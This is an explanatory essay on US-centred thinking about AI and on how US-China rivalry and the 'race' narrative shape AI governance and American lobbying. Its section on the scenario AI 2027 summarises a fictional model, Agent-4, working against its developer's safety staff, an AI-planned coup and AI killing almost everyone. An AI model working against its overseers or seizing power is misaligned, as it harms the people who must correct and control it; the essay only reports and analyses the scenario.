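# US-centred thinking about AI and the effect of US-China rivalry on AI governance

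## The United States, China and the questions at issue

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Both governments treat the technology as a source of national power, and politicians and executives in Washington commonly describe its development as a race that the United States has to win. Legislators cite the race to argue against safety rules, and companies cite it to explain why they cannot slow down. Critics of this way of talking say that Americans mistake their own companies and worries for the state of AI everywhere. A separate criticism is that talk of a race helps bring on the dangers of one. Much of the disagreement arises because people use the same words in different senses.

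### The technology

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. A general-purpose model can write code, translate a contract and answer a medical question, where older systems did one job each. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats frontier models as the subset at or near the state of the art, which leaves open where the subset begins. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses no fixed threshold and goes by capability, on the view that the frontier moves as the technology improves and as people give models new tools and permissions. With a fixed threshold, a company can tell in advance whether the law covers it, but the threshold becomes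 outdated as training grows and more models cross it. California's was near the top of the field when it was set, since the largest training runs probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Those operations are a measure of compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. One operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and 10<sup>26</sup> of them is a hundred million billion billion. Advanced chips in data centres carry them out. The main type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* puts the American company Nvidia's share of the GPU market at about 92 percent. Because chips are physical goods from a handful of suppliers, compute is the ingredient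 of AI that a government can most easily withhold from another country.

Training an AI model produces a very long list of numbers, called its parameters or weights. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, so it can refuse a customer or switch the model off. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published. In July 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), developers anywhere may now download it, run it on their own machines and adapt it. Moonshot cannot take those copies back. Open release spreads the technology cheaply, but it also makes misuse harder to prevent and trace. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists this difficulty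 among the limits of present safeguards.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI, and the paper compares the possible gap between superintelligence and humans to the gap between humans and frogs. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be quick, because AI that can do AI research could help build a better successor, which could then do the same. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion, and they disagree about whether it will happen.

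AGI has no agreed definition, and Scott's *Beyond the Space Race* uses this to argue against the idea of AGI as a destination. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts put the chance that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50 percent. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it is already here. The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so a Chinese official who promotes it may mean something much more modest than AGI. Since September 2026, the White House has used "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI of every kind. President Donald Trump prefers this term because, he says, "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the US and Chinese governments is therefore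 about AI in general.

### The companies

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) gives a short list of American model makers. Three started out as model builders (OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI), and the rest are older technology giants that now make their own models, chiefly Google, along with Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Gul sees only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google competing at the very front, with their models Claude, GPT and Gemini.

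The Chinese list is long and includes more unlikely developers. DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, the e-commerce group Alibaba makes Qwen, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot and the Seedance video generator. Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun, Baichuan, MiniMax and Xiaomi, which sells more than a hundred kinds of product, also maintain model families. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan joined them with LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips.

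American frontier companies mostly keep their models closed, while Chinese companies publish weights much more often, with exceptions such as Doubao. Gul also says that American companies are trying to build AGI while Chinese companies are more concerned with practical uses. How accurate that contrast is remains one of the main disputes.

### From the 2017 plan to the 2026 summits

In 2017 the Chinese government published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which treated AI as a major source of national strength. In October 2022 the American government restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, which was its largest move against that ambition.

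Few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek before January 2025, when it became famous for R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that American technology stocks lost about $1 trillion in value and that R1 briefly matched the best American model the following month. On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". A few days later China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan, which called for international cooperation through the United Nations.

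Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, then met three times in 2026. Their Beijing summit on 14 and 15 May produced few major new deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). At the White House on 24 September, they launched the AI dialogue and agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes warm gestures at that meeting amid new friction over chips. A fourth meeting should follow in Miami in December, at the summit of the Group of 20 large economies.

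### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about the United States, China and AI tend to slide between three claims:

1. Discussion of AI is too centred on the United States. People take American companies, laws, politics and values as the default when they reason about AI anywhere.
2. The United States and China are racing to AGI. Both want it, and each is trying to get it before the other.
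3. Rivalry between the two countries rules out coordination on AI.

Any one of these can be true while the other two are false.

It may be that only the complaint about US-centred discussion is true. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) comes close to describing this case in one passage, which holds that the race to AGI is mostly among companies headquartered in the United States and that the stronger versions of the race story come almost exclusively from the West. If so, Americans have wrongly assumed that China is part of a race among their own companies. The two countries would not be racing each other to AGI, and nothing about the situation would stop their governments from agreeing where they want the same thing.

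The space race shows that a race can be real without the other two claims being true. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to reach the moon first. No other country was a contender, so an observer who concentrated on those two and followed both closely was not being parochial. Yet both joined the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, two years before the landing. Two governments could likewise race in earnest to build AGI and still have a treaty about what neither will do.

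Coordination can also fail without a race to AGI or American bias. Even if Beijing cared about AI in factories and hospitals and had no interest in AGI, and American analysts reported this correctly, the two governments might still refuse each other's inspectors because of Taiwan or a trade dispute unrelated to AI. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs article, the researcher Emmie Hine is pessimistic for roughly this reason. She thinks geopolitical issues are probably too entrenched for the two countries to promote harmonious global governance together. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that at Shenzhen Xi asked for coordination against AI safety risks and, in the same meeting, told the American side to "do the right thing" on Taiwan.

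In practice, people link these claims together. A hawk may argue that China is racing to AGI and would therefore cheat on any agreement, so speed is the only protection left. A sceptic may argue that the race is a story Americans tell, so there is no race and cooperation is available to anyone who asks. Both arguments have gaps. For example, someone can believe that Americans understand Chinese AI poorly and be more worried about China as a result. Gul observes that Chinese releases often surprise even experienced China watchers, and an observer who looks only at American companies will be surprised more often.

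The September summit refutes the claim about coordination if it means that rivals can agree on nothing. But Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the new channel, or what each government would tell the other. A weaker claim is still tenable, namely that rivalry prevents any agreement that would require either country to give up something it values.

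### What "race" can mean

Whether the United States and China are racing depends on what "race" means. The word can refer to at least four kinds of competition, and evidence for one kind is often poor evidence for another.

The race metaphor most naturally suggests a contest to a finish line, in which whoever arrives first wins. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) attributes this view to American national security circles, which it says picture a sprint to AGI that will be over in a few years. A finish line exists only if the winner gains something that the runner-up cannot soon copy. This is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals lastingly. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the writer Dan Wang, who traces the term to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*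 and gives two ways such an advantage might arise. A superintelligence might cripple an adversary's military command through cyberattacks, or it might improve itself so fast that nobody could catch up.

Wang doubts it, because he thinks Chinese companies are close enough behind to reach superintelligence soon after American ones, and because the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either. Graylin notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that this monopoly lasted four years. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy Institute piece, accepts the comparison only in part. It mattered enormously in the Second World War who got the bomb first, but coming second or third mattered much less in the Cold War. So the argument depends on how quickly a leader could turn a lead into lasting control, and on whether it would be willing to. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication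 on law and national security, concludes that an AI arms race has no finish line short of conquering a peaceful competitor.

An arms race can continue without a defined end, because each country builds in response to the other. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who said at a hearing, "We are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence." Misjudging relative strength is a greater danger in such a race than coming second. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two governments could reach different conclusions about who is stronger, and both could enter a war expecting to win. They also expect a race to encourage governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, which would leave people less time to think in a crisis.

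Commercial competition is a contest between companies for customers, staff and investment, largely regardless of nationality. OpenAI's nearest rivals are American. Chinese developers, in Graylin's account, compete with one another far more than they coordinate against the United States, and The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three big names from other parts of the technology industry joining the field. Firms also build on foreign rivals' work, as the American coding company Cursor did when it based one of its models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This competition would push companies to hurry even if the two governments were on good terms.

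Finally, the two countries compete over whose technology the world adopts. A less capable model can win because it is cheaper or because a government can run it on its own machines. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in July 2026 that Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over a year on Hugging Face, the main public library of open models. Xinhua has an interest in advertising such numbers, and downloads are weak evidence of use. But Singapore's government-backed AI programme built its latest regional model on Qwen, and Malaysia announced a national system based on DeepSeek. Describing the rivalry as a two-country race leaves out such choices by third countries. RAND's proposed alternative to the AGI sprint, a "diffusion marathon", also concerns adoption, but mainly inside the American economy.

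Even careful writers shift from one meaning to another. Graylin argues that chip restrictions have failed to preserve the American lead in capability, citing an April 2026 ranking in which four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. He also says that low prices are driving their popularity. Wide use of a cheap model is evidence of adoption, but it is little evidence of which country would reach AGI first.

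## How discussion of AI centres on the United States

Critics of US-centred framing object to four habits: listening mostly to Americans, treating American companies and laws as the standard case, mistaking American values for neutral ones, and noticing other countries only as threats or markets. These habits can occur separately, and each leads to a different kind of mistake. For example, a Brazilian newspaper could quote only Californians and still reject their values.

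### Who speaks

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Three dealt with general rules for AI, and the others with journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. The subcommittee heard 21 witnesses over 15 hours. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation and coded the testimony statement by statement. Industry witnesses kept saying that AI will bring enormous benefits and that its development is inevitable, and they kept expressing a set of beliefs that Leach calls AI nationalism. Senators then took up all three ideas.

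In Leach's table, eight of the 21 witnesses are from the technology industry and five more have a partial or past tie to it. (The text counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, which does not match the table.) Only one witness, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had an affiliation outside the United States, in Montreal.

A Senate subcommittee can be expected to call American witnesses, but listeners can mistake the range of opinion in the room for the range of what is possible. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, did not expect a pause in development because companies were in a "gold rush". That is a reasonable guess about how American companies will behave, but weak evidence about what governments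 could stop if they wanted to. The senators also had access to other views, since Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both testified, had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

Leach's method can show that these ideas were present, but not how common they were. Leach looked for framings that favour industry, and the paper quotes representative passages without counting them. It also makes no comparison with another country's legislature.

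Of 193 countries, 118 had joined none of seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, according to *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. The initiatives included the 2019 principles of the OECD and the Group of 20, the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention, a G7 statement, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

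| Regional group | Countries in none of the seven | Countries in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 0 | 29 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 23 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 | 33 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 54 |
| Africa | 48 | 54 |

Seven countries had joined every initiative in the sample: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The choice of sample partly guaranteed this, because these are the members of the G7 and no other country could join a G7 statement. The group that chose the sample also left out regional agreements and everything done at the UN itself. If it had counted the General Assembly, where every country has a seat, all countries would have taken part in at least one initiative.

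So the count mainly measures how far rich countries' groups leave out poorer countries. It is poor evidence that Americans in particular dominate, because six of the seven governments that belong to every group are not American. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, says that India and the African Union played an active role at the 2025 Paris summit, but that over 100 countries still have no meaningful voice in AI governance. Governments that took no part in drafting a rule have not committed to following it, and the drafters may learn of their objections only when the rule fails abroad.

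### American companies and laws as the standard case

People who think of Claude or GPT when they hear "AI model" will design rules for closed models. Under these rules, the owner must vet customers, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. This can bind a few companies in California, but it does nothing about the copies of Kimi K3 that people already run on their own machines.

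American law easily becomes the standard case too. At the hearing on deepfakes, Rijul Gupta, the head of a company called Deep Media, described a state-driven Chinese approach to regulation, a rights-driven European one and a market-driven American one. He took this scheme from a law professor's book and used it to warn senators against copying China. The scheme does look beyond the United States, but it leaves countries such as Brazil and Singapore only a choice among the three models.

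Some American rules also apply to foreign companies, which makes it easy to overlook those companies' own governments. The American chip controls of October 2022 pulled Japan and the Netherlands into the contest with China against their will, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Both countries still resist parts of the rules, including the limits on what buyers may do with the goods, but an analyst who read only the American regulation would think the matter was settled.

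### Values that pass as neutral

Leach uses "AI nationalism" to mean the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. In the hearings, this belief often appeared as a contrast with China. Senator Chris Coons said that China insists on AI that reinforces the Communist Party's core values, and he asked how to promote AI that strengthens "open markets, open societies, and democracy". Coons may be right about China, and many people outside the United States share his preference. But open markets are a contested value, and a democracy may prefer to protect its own AI companies from American ones.

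Strategists make a similar leap. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* collects statements from people who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate all others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, would wait until the United States is clearly winning, then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits if it accepts limits on the spread of the technology. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, hopes for "a world where democracies have the upper hand". Both men are open about which side they want to win, but the weak point in their thinking is the assumption that democracies form a single side.

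*Why We Must Move Past US-China AI Cold War Binary Thinking* (Vota, 2025) reports that Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has asked why a country of 200 million people cannot create its own AI instead of relying on China, the United States, South Korea or Japan. He does not distinguish between China and the three democracies on that list. Someone who expects Brazil to welcome American leadership because both countries are democracies will misread him.

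Such assumptions can also affect measurements. Vota points out that most major language models still do worse in languages other than English, so a test in English can overstate how well a model will work elsewhere.

### Threats and markets

Much American writing about AI treats China as a threat and all other countries as customers. The Chinese government takes a similar view of the United States and the rest of the world. An article in Just Security, a journal on law and national security, compares the two governments' AI plans and concludes that both see themselves as racing for global market share and control of technical standards.

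People with a US-centred view of AI expect each country to choose a supplier and stay with it. Vota, who writes for people running technology projects in poorer countries, says they feel pressure to pick sides. Yet the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) agreed in 2024 to cooperate on AI with both the United States and China. Developers in poorer countries often take an open model from an American, Chinese or European company and train it further on local languages. This is a sensible way to avoid depending on anyone, though it can look like indecision to people in Washington.

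### *AI 2027* as a worked example

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story of how superintelligence might arrive. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and presents the story as a prediction rather than a recommendation. US Vice President JD Vance has said that he read it.

In the scenario AI 2027, the White House and a fictional American company, OpenBrain, make most of the decisions. China's leaders commit to the AI race in mid-2026. They bring the country's best researchers together under one company, DeepCent, and send most new chips to a single protected site. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-2. By the autumn, OpenBrain's safety staff have evidence that a later model, Agent-4, is working against them, and a committee of company and government officials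 must decide whether to keep using it. DeepCent is two months behind. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the Americans rebuild their systems more carefully and stay ahead.

*AI 2027* portrays other countries mostly as onlookers. Britain has an agreement to see the fictional company OpenBrain's models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only public release as deployment, so Britain does not see the models it keeps internal. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them, but the committee overseeing OpenBrain votes to continue. Taiwan, which makes more than 80 percent of American AI chips, appears mainly as territory that Chinese hawks want to blockade or invade. In the scenario's slowdown ending, the Middle East, Africa and South America look on, "recognizing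 their growing irrelevance in global affairs". Around 2030, a coup planned by AI systems brings elections to China, and countries join a world government under "obvious US control".

Some of this focus on the United States may be good forecasting. An American company with a secret lead might well not tell its allies, and a story about that is not biased merely because the main actors are American. A better test for bias is to change the assumptions about other countries and see which conclusions still hold.

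The assumption about China's aims matters most. In the real summer of 2026, Moonshot published the weights of its largest model and a food-delivery company joined an already crowded field of AI developers. This does not look like a country merging its researchers into one secretive project, though a hidden state project could also exist. If China never made the push that the story describes, DeepCent would probably be more than two months behind, and the argument for continuing with Agent-4 would lose its main support. OpenBrain would still have American rivals, but in July 2027 they are only approaching the level it reached in January, so it would have roughly six months to spare instead of two.

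Some conclusions in the summary of *AI 2027* depend on China much more than others. The warning that AI systems may develop unintended goals depends on how companies train them, so it holds whatever China wants. The claim that an international race will lead to cut corners on safety holds only if a foreign competitor is close behind. The prediction that the race ends in "war, a deal, or effective surrender" requires at least a foreign government that fears American superintelligence. China could fear it without wanting to build superintelligence itself, so the pressure for a deal might outlast the race.

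China also asks for a treaty, but its overtures to American diplomats in August 2027 lead nowhere. In November, in the race ending, the Chinese leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, and OpenBrain's executives ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" Readers who take the story as a warning about Chinese theft will miss that the obstacle to an agreement is by then in Washington, which is at least as relevant to policy as the theft.

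Different choices by other states could also change the ending. If the countries calling for a pause could withhold chips or chipmaking machines, the committee would not decide alone. A second frontier company would also complicate the scenario. *AI 2027 Response*, an online critique, argues that the scenario is too bipolar and overlooks other "major US companies". It lists Mistral, a French company, as "possibly" one of them.

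In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a sequel, *AI 2040*, which recommends that the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it calls for a deal between "all major world powers", with companies in several countries building AI slowly and in the open. China is now a partner, and more countries have a role. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan still expects China's leaders to agree once they understand the stakes. He argues that they might understand them and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to an international project that exposes their research and weakens the Party, a preference the plan treats as a lack of understanding.

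### The case for the focus

A defender of the American focus can grant most of this and still argue that American decisions deserve the most attention because they matter most. The figures give this argument real support. All three companies that Gul places at the very front are American. According to research that Vota cites, the United States exceeds China, the European Union and the rest of the world combined in company-held patents and in companies' market value.

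The American share depends on the measure. At least fifteen Chinese companies have their own model families, about twice the number on Gul's list of American companies. The European Union is level with China on company patents, so that measure gives no reason to single out China as the rival. Compute is harder to count because companies keep much of their chip inventory private. *AI 2027* puts American companies' share of the world's AI compute in August 2027 at 70 percent and China's at 10 percent, but these figures are inputs to a forecast rather than measurements.

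The defence works well for predicting who will build the next frontier system. The most serious challenge to it comes from *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), an Oxford proposal for other countries to build frontier models together. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This would include a Canadian who has spent twenty years in San Francisco. The figure suggests that American companies depend heavily on foreign talent, but not that this talent would leave. *Blueprint* also concedes that its coalition would probably need much more investment to keep up with the frontier.

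The defence works less well for predicting what governments can regulate. If the worst dangers appear first in the most capable models, a law that binds three American companies covers much of the risk, at least until others catch up. But it does not cover a model that anyone can download, and American chip controls need help from other governments, which have their own views about them. A country's share of the world's compute does not help predict what its government wants, or what a body such as the African Union will ask for.

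### A better comparison of the same two countries

Many writers correct American bias by looking more carefully at China. They point out that Washington judges leadership in AI by computing scale, market value and benchmark scores, while Beijing cares more about how widely AI spreads through public services and industry. Turbov (2026) accepts this distinction in *Beyond the AI arms race*, an essay from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, but argues that it leaves the main problem in place because such writers have "refined the scoreboard while leaving the two-player game unquestioned". Graylin, for example, disputes much of the race story but still writes about how America should deal with China.

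Turbov and his colleagues analysed a decade of policy documents, 1,041 in total, from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO, ASEAN, the African Union and the Group of 20. They found similar priorities almost everywhere, including accountability for automated decisions, data protection, help for workers, and uses of AI in health and climate policy. They had expected rivalry to have split these bodies into camps.

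The methods differ, and Turbov's main example is transparency. The Asia-Pacific economies in APEC want officials to keep the final say and to consider a use of AI before it begins. ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms, and the Group of 20 relies on shared principles that each member applies in its own way. Turbov calls these approaches functionally equivalent because in his view they all let people examine, contest and correct a decision. Governments could therefore cooperate without adopting the same rules.

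This is good evidence that focusing on two countries leaves out a lot of activity. The claim of equivalence is weaker, because telling someone that an AI helped to refuse their loan does not give them a way to challenge the refusal, and an official's approval in advance may not help them at all. Policy documents also reflect what organisations want to appear to support, and almost no organisation publicly opposes accountability. Turbov expects the agreement to last because it grew out of shared problems rather than negotiation, but it has yet to hold in a case where keeping to it would require a government to give something up.

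The priorities he lists mostly concern how AI is used, and none of them would slow a training run in California or Beijing. The African Union can be left out of a discussion of who might build superintelligence with little loss, but an account of how hospitals in Nairobi will use a Chinese open-weight model has to include it, however well that account describes Washington and Beijing.

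## How the race narrative is used in American politics

People in Washington usually invoke the race narrative to ask for a policy. They argue that China is close behind in AI and that whoever builds advanced AI first will stay ahead for good, so the government should drop a rule, fund a programme or allow a sale. Samm Sacks, who studies China at the think tank New America, describes the method in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Transformer's history of the narrative: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

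### From a claim about China to a demand

The race narrative starts with a claim about what China wants and how close it is to getting it. China's 2017 AI plan set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. That goal is ambitious, but a country could lead the world in factory robots and medical software without trying to build AGI, so the plan alone does not show that China is racing to build it.

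The race narrative also includes a prediction that the first country to build advanced AI will gain a lasting advantage. Nobody has yet seen a lead of a few months in AI become permanent, and even institutions that take the contest seriously are unsure what to expect. In *Import AI 473*, Clark summarises a RAND paper on how the United States could secure an advantage on the way to superintelligence. RAND advises spending money on keeping options open, because so much about the path is unknown.

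The demand itself needs its own evidence, which speakers supply least often. Suppose a bill would require safety tests before a company releases a model. To know whether the bill helps China, a legislator would need to know how long the tests take, how large the American lead is, and whether Chinese developers face similar delays. Speakers tend to assume that Chinese developers face none. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, points out that China has a growing body of data protection law, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the country has no rules.

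### From the 2017 plan to "Situational Awareness"

American technology and defence circles reacted to the 2017 plan at once. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as consequential as the space race. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI asked American intelligence officials for billions in government money, saying that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project". According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, one official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

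In their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage: Rhetoric and Risks*, the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh separated the dangers of a race, and of somebody winning it, from the dangers of the rhetoric alone. They argued that even if no race existed, talk of one could start it, and could crowd out the careful discussion that a powerful technology needs. There is a little evidence for the second effect, from a single remark at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Sacks was there when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

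In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the US Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He said that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. A photograph of his notes showed a prepared answer in case a senator proposed splitting up the company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies."

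Other companies used the same defence against competition law. In 2021 a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that several antitrust bills would endanger national security. Twelve former senior defence officials then signed a letter making a similar argument. As the AI Now Institute recounts, a *Politico* investigation found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. Meanwhile, the Chinese government was tightening antitrust enforcement against its own technology giants, Alibaba and Tencent, which weakens the claim that China protects its largest companies while the United States holds its own back.

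These early versions of the narrative were mostly about market share. The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up under former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, presented the race as a contest for national power. In its 2021 report, the commission recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial developers, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. When the commission closed that October, Schmidt founded a private successor with the same goals, the Special Competitive Studies Project.

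After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, senior people in the Biden administration began to worry about AGI in particular. Three ideas spread among them: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would dominate. These ideas implied that a single breakthrough could decide the race, so the argument no longer depended on China winning customers or contracts.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" (2024) is the best-known statement of this version. He expected China's leaders to recognise the importance of AGI and thought that "the free world's very survival" depended on the outcome of the race. He wanted America to spend a trillion dollars on computing and power plants. Shortly after publishing the essay, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. By 2026 it reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion.

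### Campaigns against regulation

The race narrative's first big test in a legislature was California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required companies to run safety tests on their most powerful models before release. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he mainly objected that it singled out large and expensive models regardless of how people used them, so it is hard to know how much the China argument contributed. California passed the milder Senate Bill 53 a year later.

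Donald Trump barely discussed AI during his 2024 campaign, but he told the YouTuber Logan Paul that "we have to take the lead over China". Smith (2025), in *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*, treats that conversation as Trump's deepest engagement with the subject before the election. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. DeepSeek released R1 the same day, and David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the model proved Trump right. Dario Amodei of Anthropic instead argued in an essay that month that R1 made chip controls more important.

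The administration then asked for advice on the AI Action Plan. OpenAI's submission of March 2025 mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every proposal. It cites Chinese competition as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright limits on training data. This reason supports some requests better than others. If Chinese developers train on copyrighted books without permission and American developers cannot, looser copyright limits would at least address a real difference between them. More government contracts for AI would bring OpenAI revenue, but their effect on China's position is much less clear.

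OpenAI's competitors made similar arguments. Google said that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition" and asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic supported the effort to maintain American dominance and warned that energy shortages could force developers to move abroad.

The finished plan proposed removing regulatory barriers, speeding up data centre construction, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the military. Companies did not get everything they asked for, and a match between a company's submission and the plan does not prove that the company influenced it, since officials already held many of these views. Several officials also came from the same circle of investors. Sacks had invested in Meta, Amazon and xAI, and Michael Kratsios, another senior technology official, had been a managing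 director at Scale AI. Scale AI's chief executive bought a newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

State laws became the main target. Opponents argue that fifty different sets of rules would burden American companies and so help China. The American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements making this argument in 2025. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Trump returned to the issue in December with an executive order, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* calls his "preemption executive order".

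The complaint about fifty sets of rules is reasonable, but it supports one national standard at least as well as it supports having no standard. The House's ban would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal safety rules.

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched a super PAC called Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future backs candidates who share its "pro-AI agenda" and opposes policies that it says "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two more super PACs, one for California and one for candidates in other states.

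### Deny China chips, or sell them

The Biden administration and Anthropic reasoned that, if America has to win, China should not have the best chips. Sacks and Nvidia, which sells those chips, started from the same premise but concluded that China should run its AI on American chips, because otherwise it will build its own. Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

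The two camps agree about China but define winning differently. People who expect AGI soon, and expect it to decide the contest, want to keep compute away from China. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Someone who believes this does not have that reason to restrict compute. Sacks defines victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which leads naturally to a policy of selling as much as possible.

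Legislators who accept that the US must beat China still have to decide whether AGI is near, and whether a country that buys foreign chips becomes dependent on them or uses them to catch up, before they can choose a chip policy. Nvidia and Anthropic each give answers that suit their business. Nvidia earns money on every chip it sells, while Anthropic sells no chips and competes with the models that Chinese companies train on them.

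A similar split has opened over open-weight models. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, says a country can win the race either by reaching superintelligence first or by publishing the open model that everyone else builds on. He thinks China already leads on the second, citing three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months, and therefore wants America to release more of its models freely. But those models would also be available in China, so this is poor advice for anyone who thinks the race will be decided by who reaches superintelligence first.

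### Would deregulation deliver?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts the race for the sake of argument and asks whether dropping safety rules would help to win it. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the doctrine that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. The doctrine is true only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. Abiri argues that all three assumptions are wrong.

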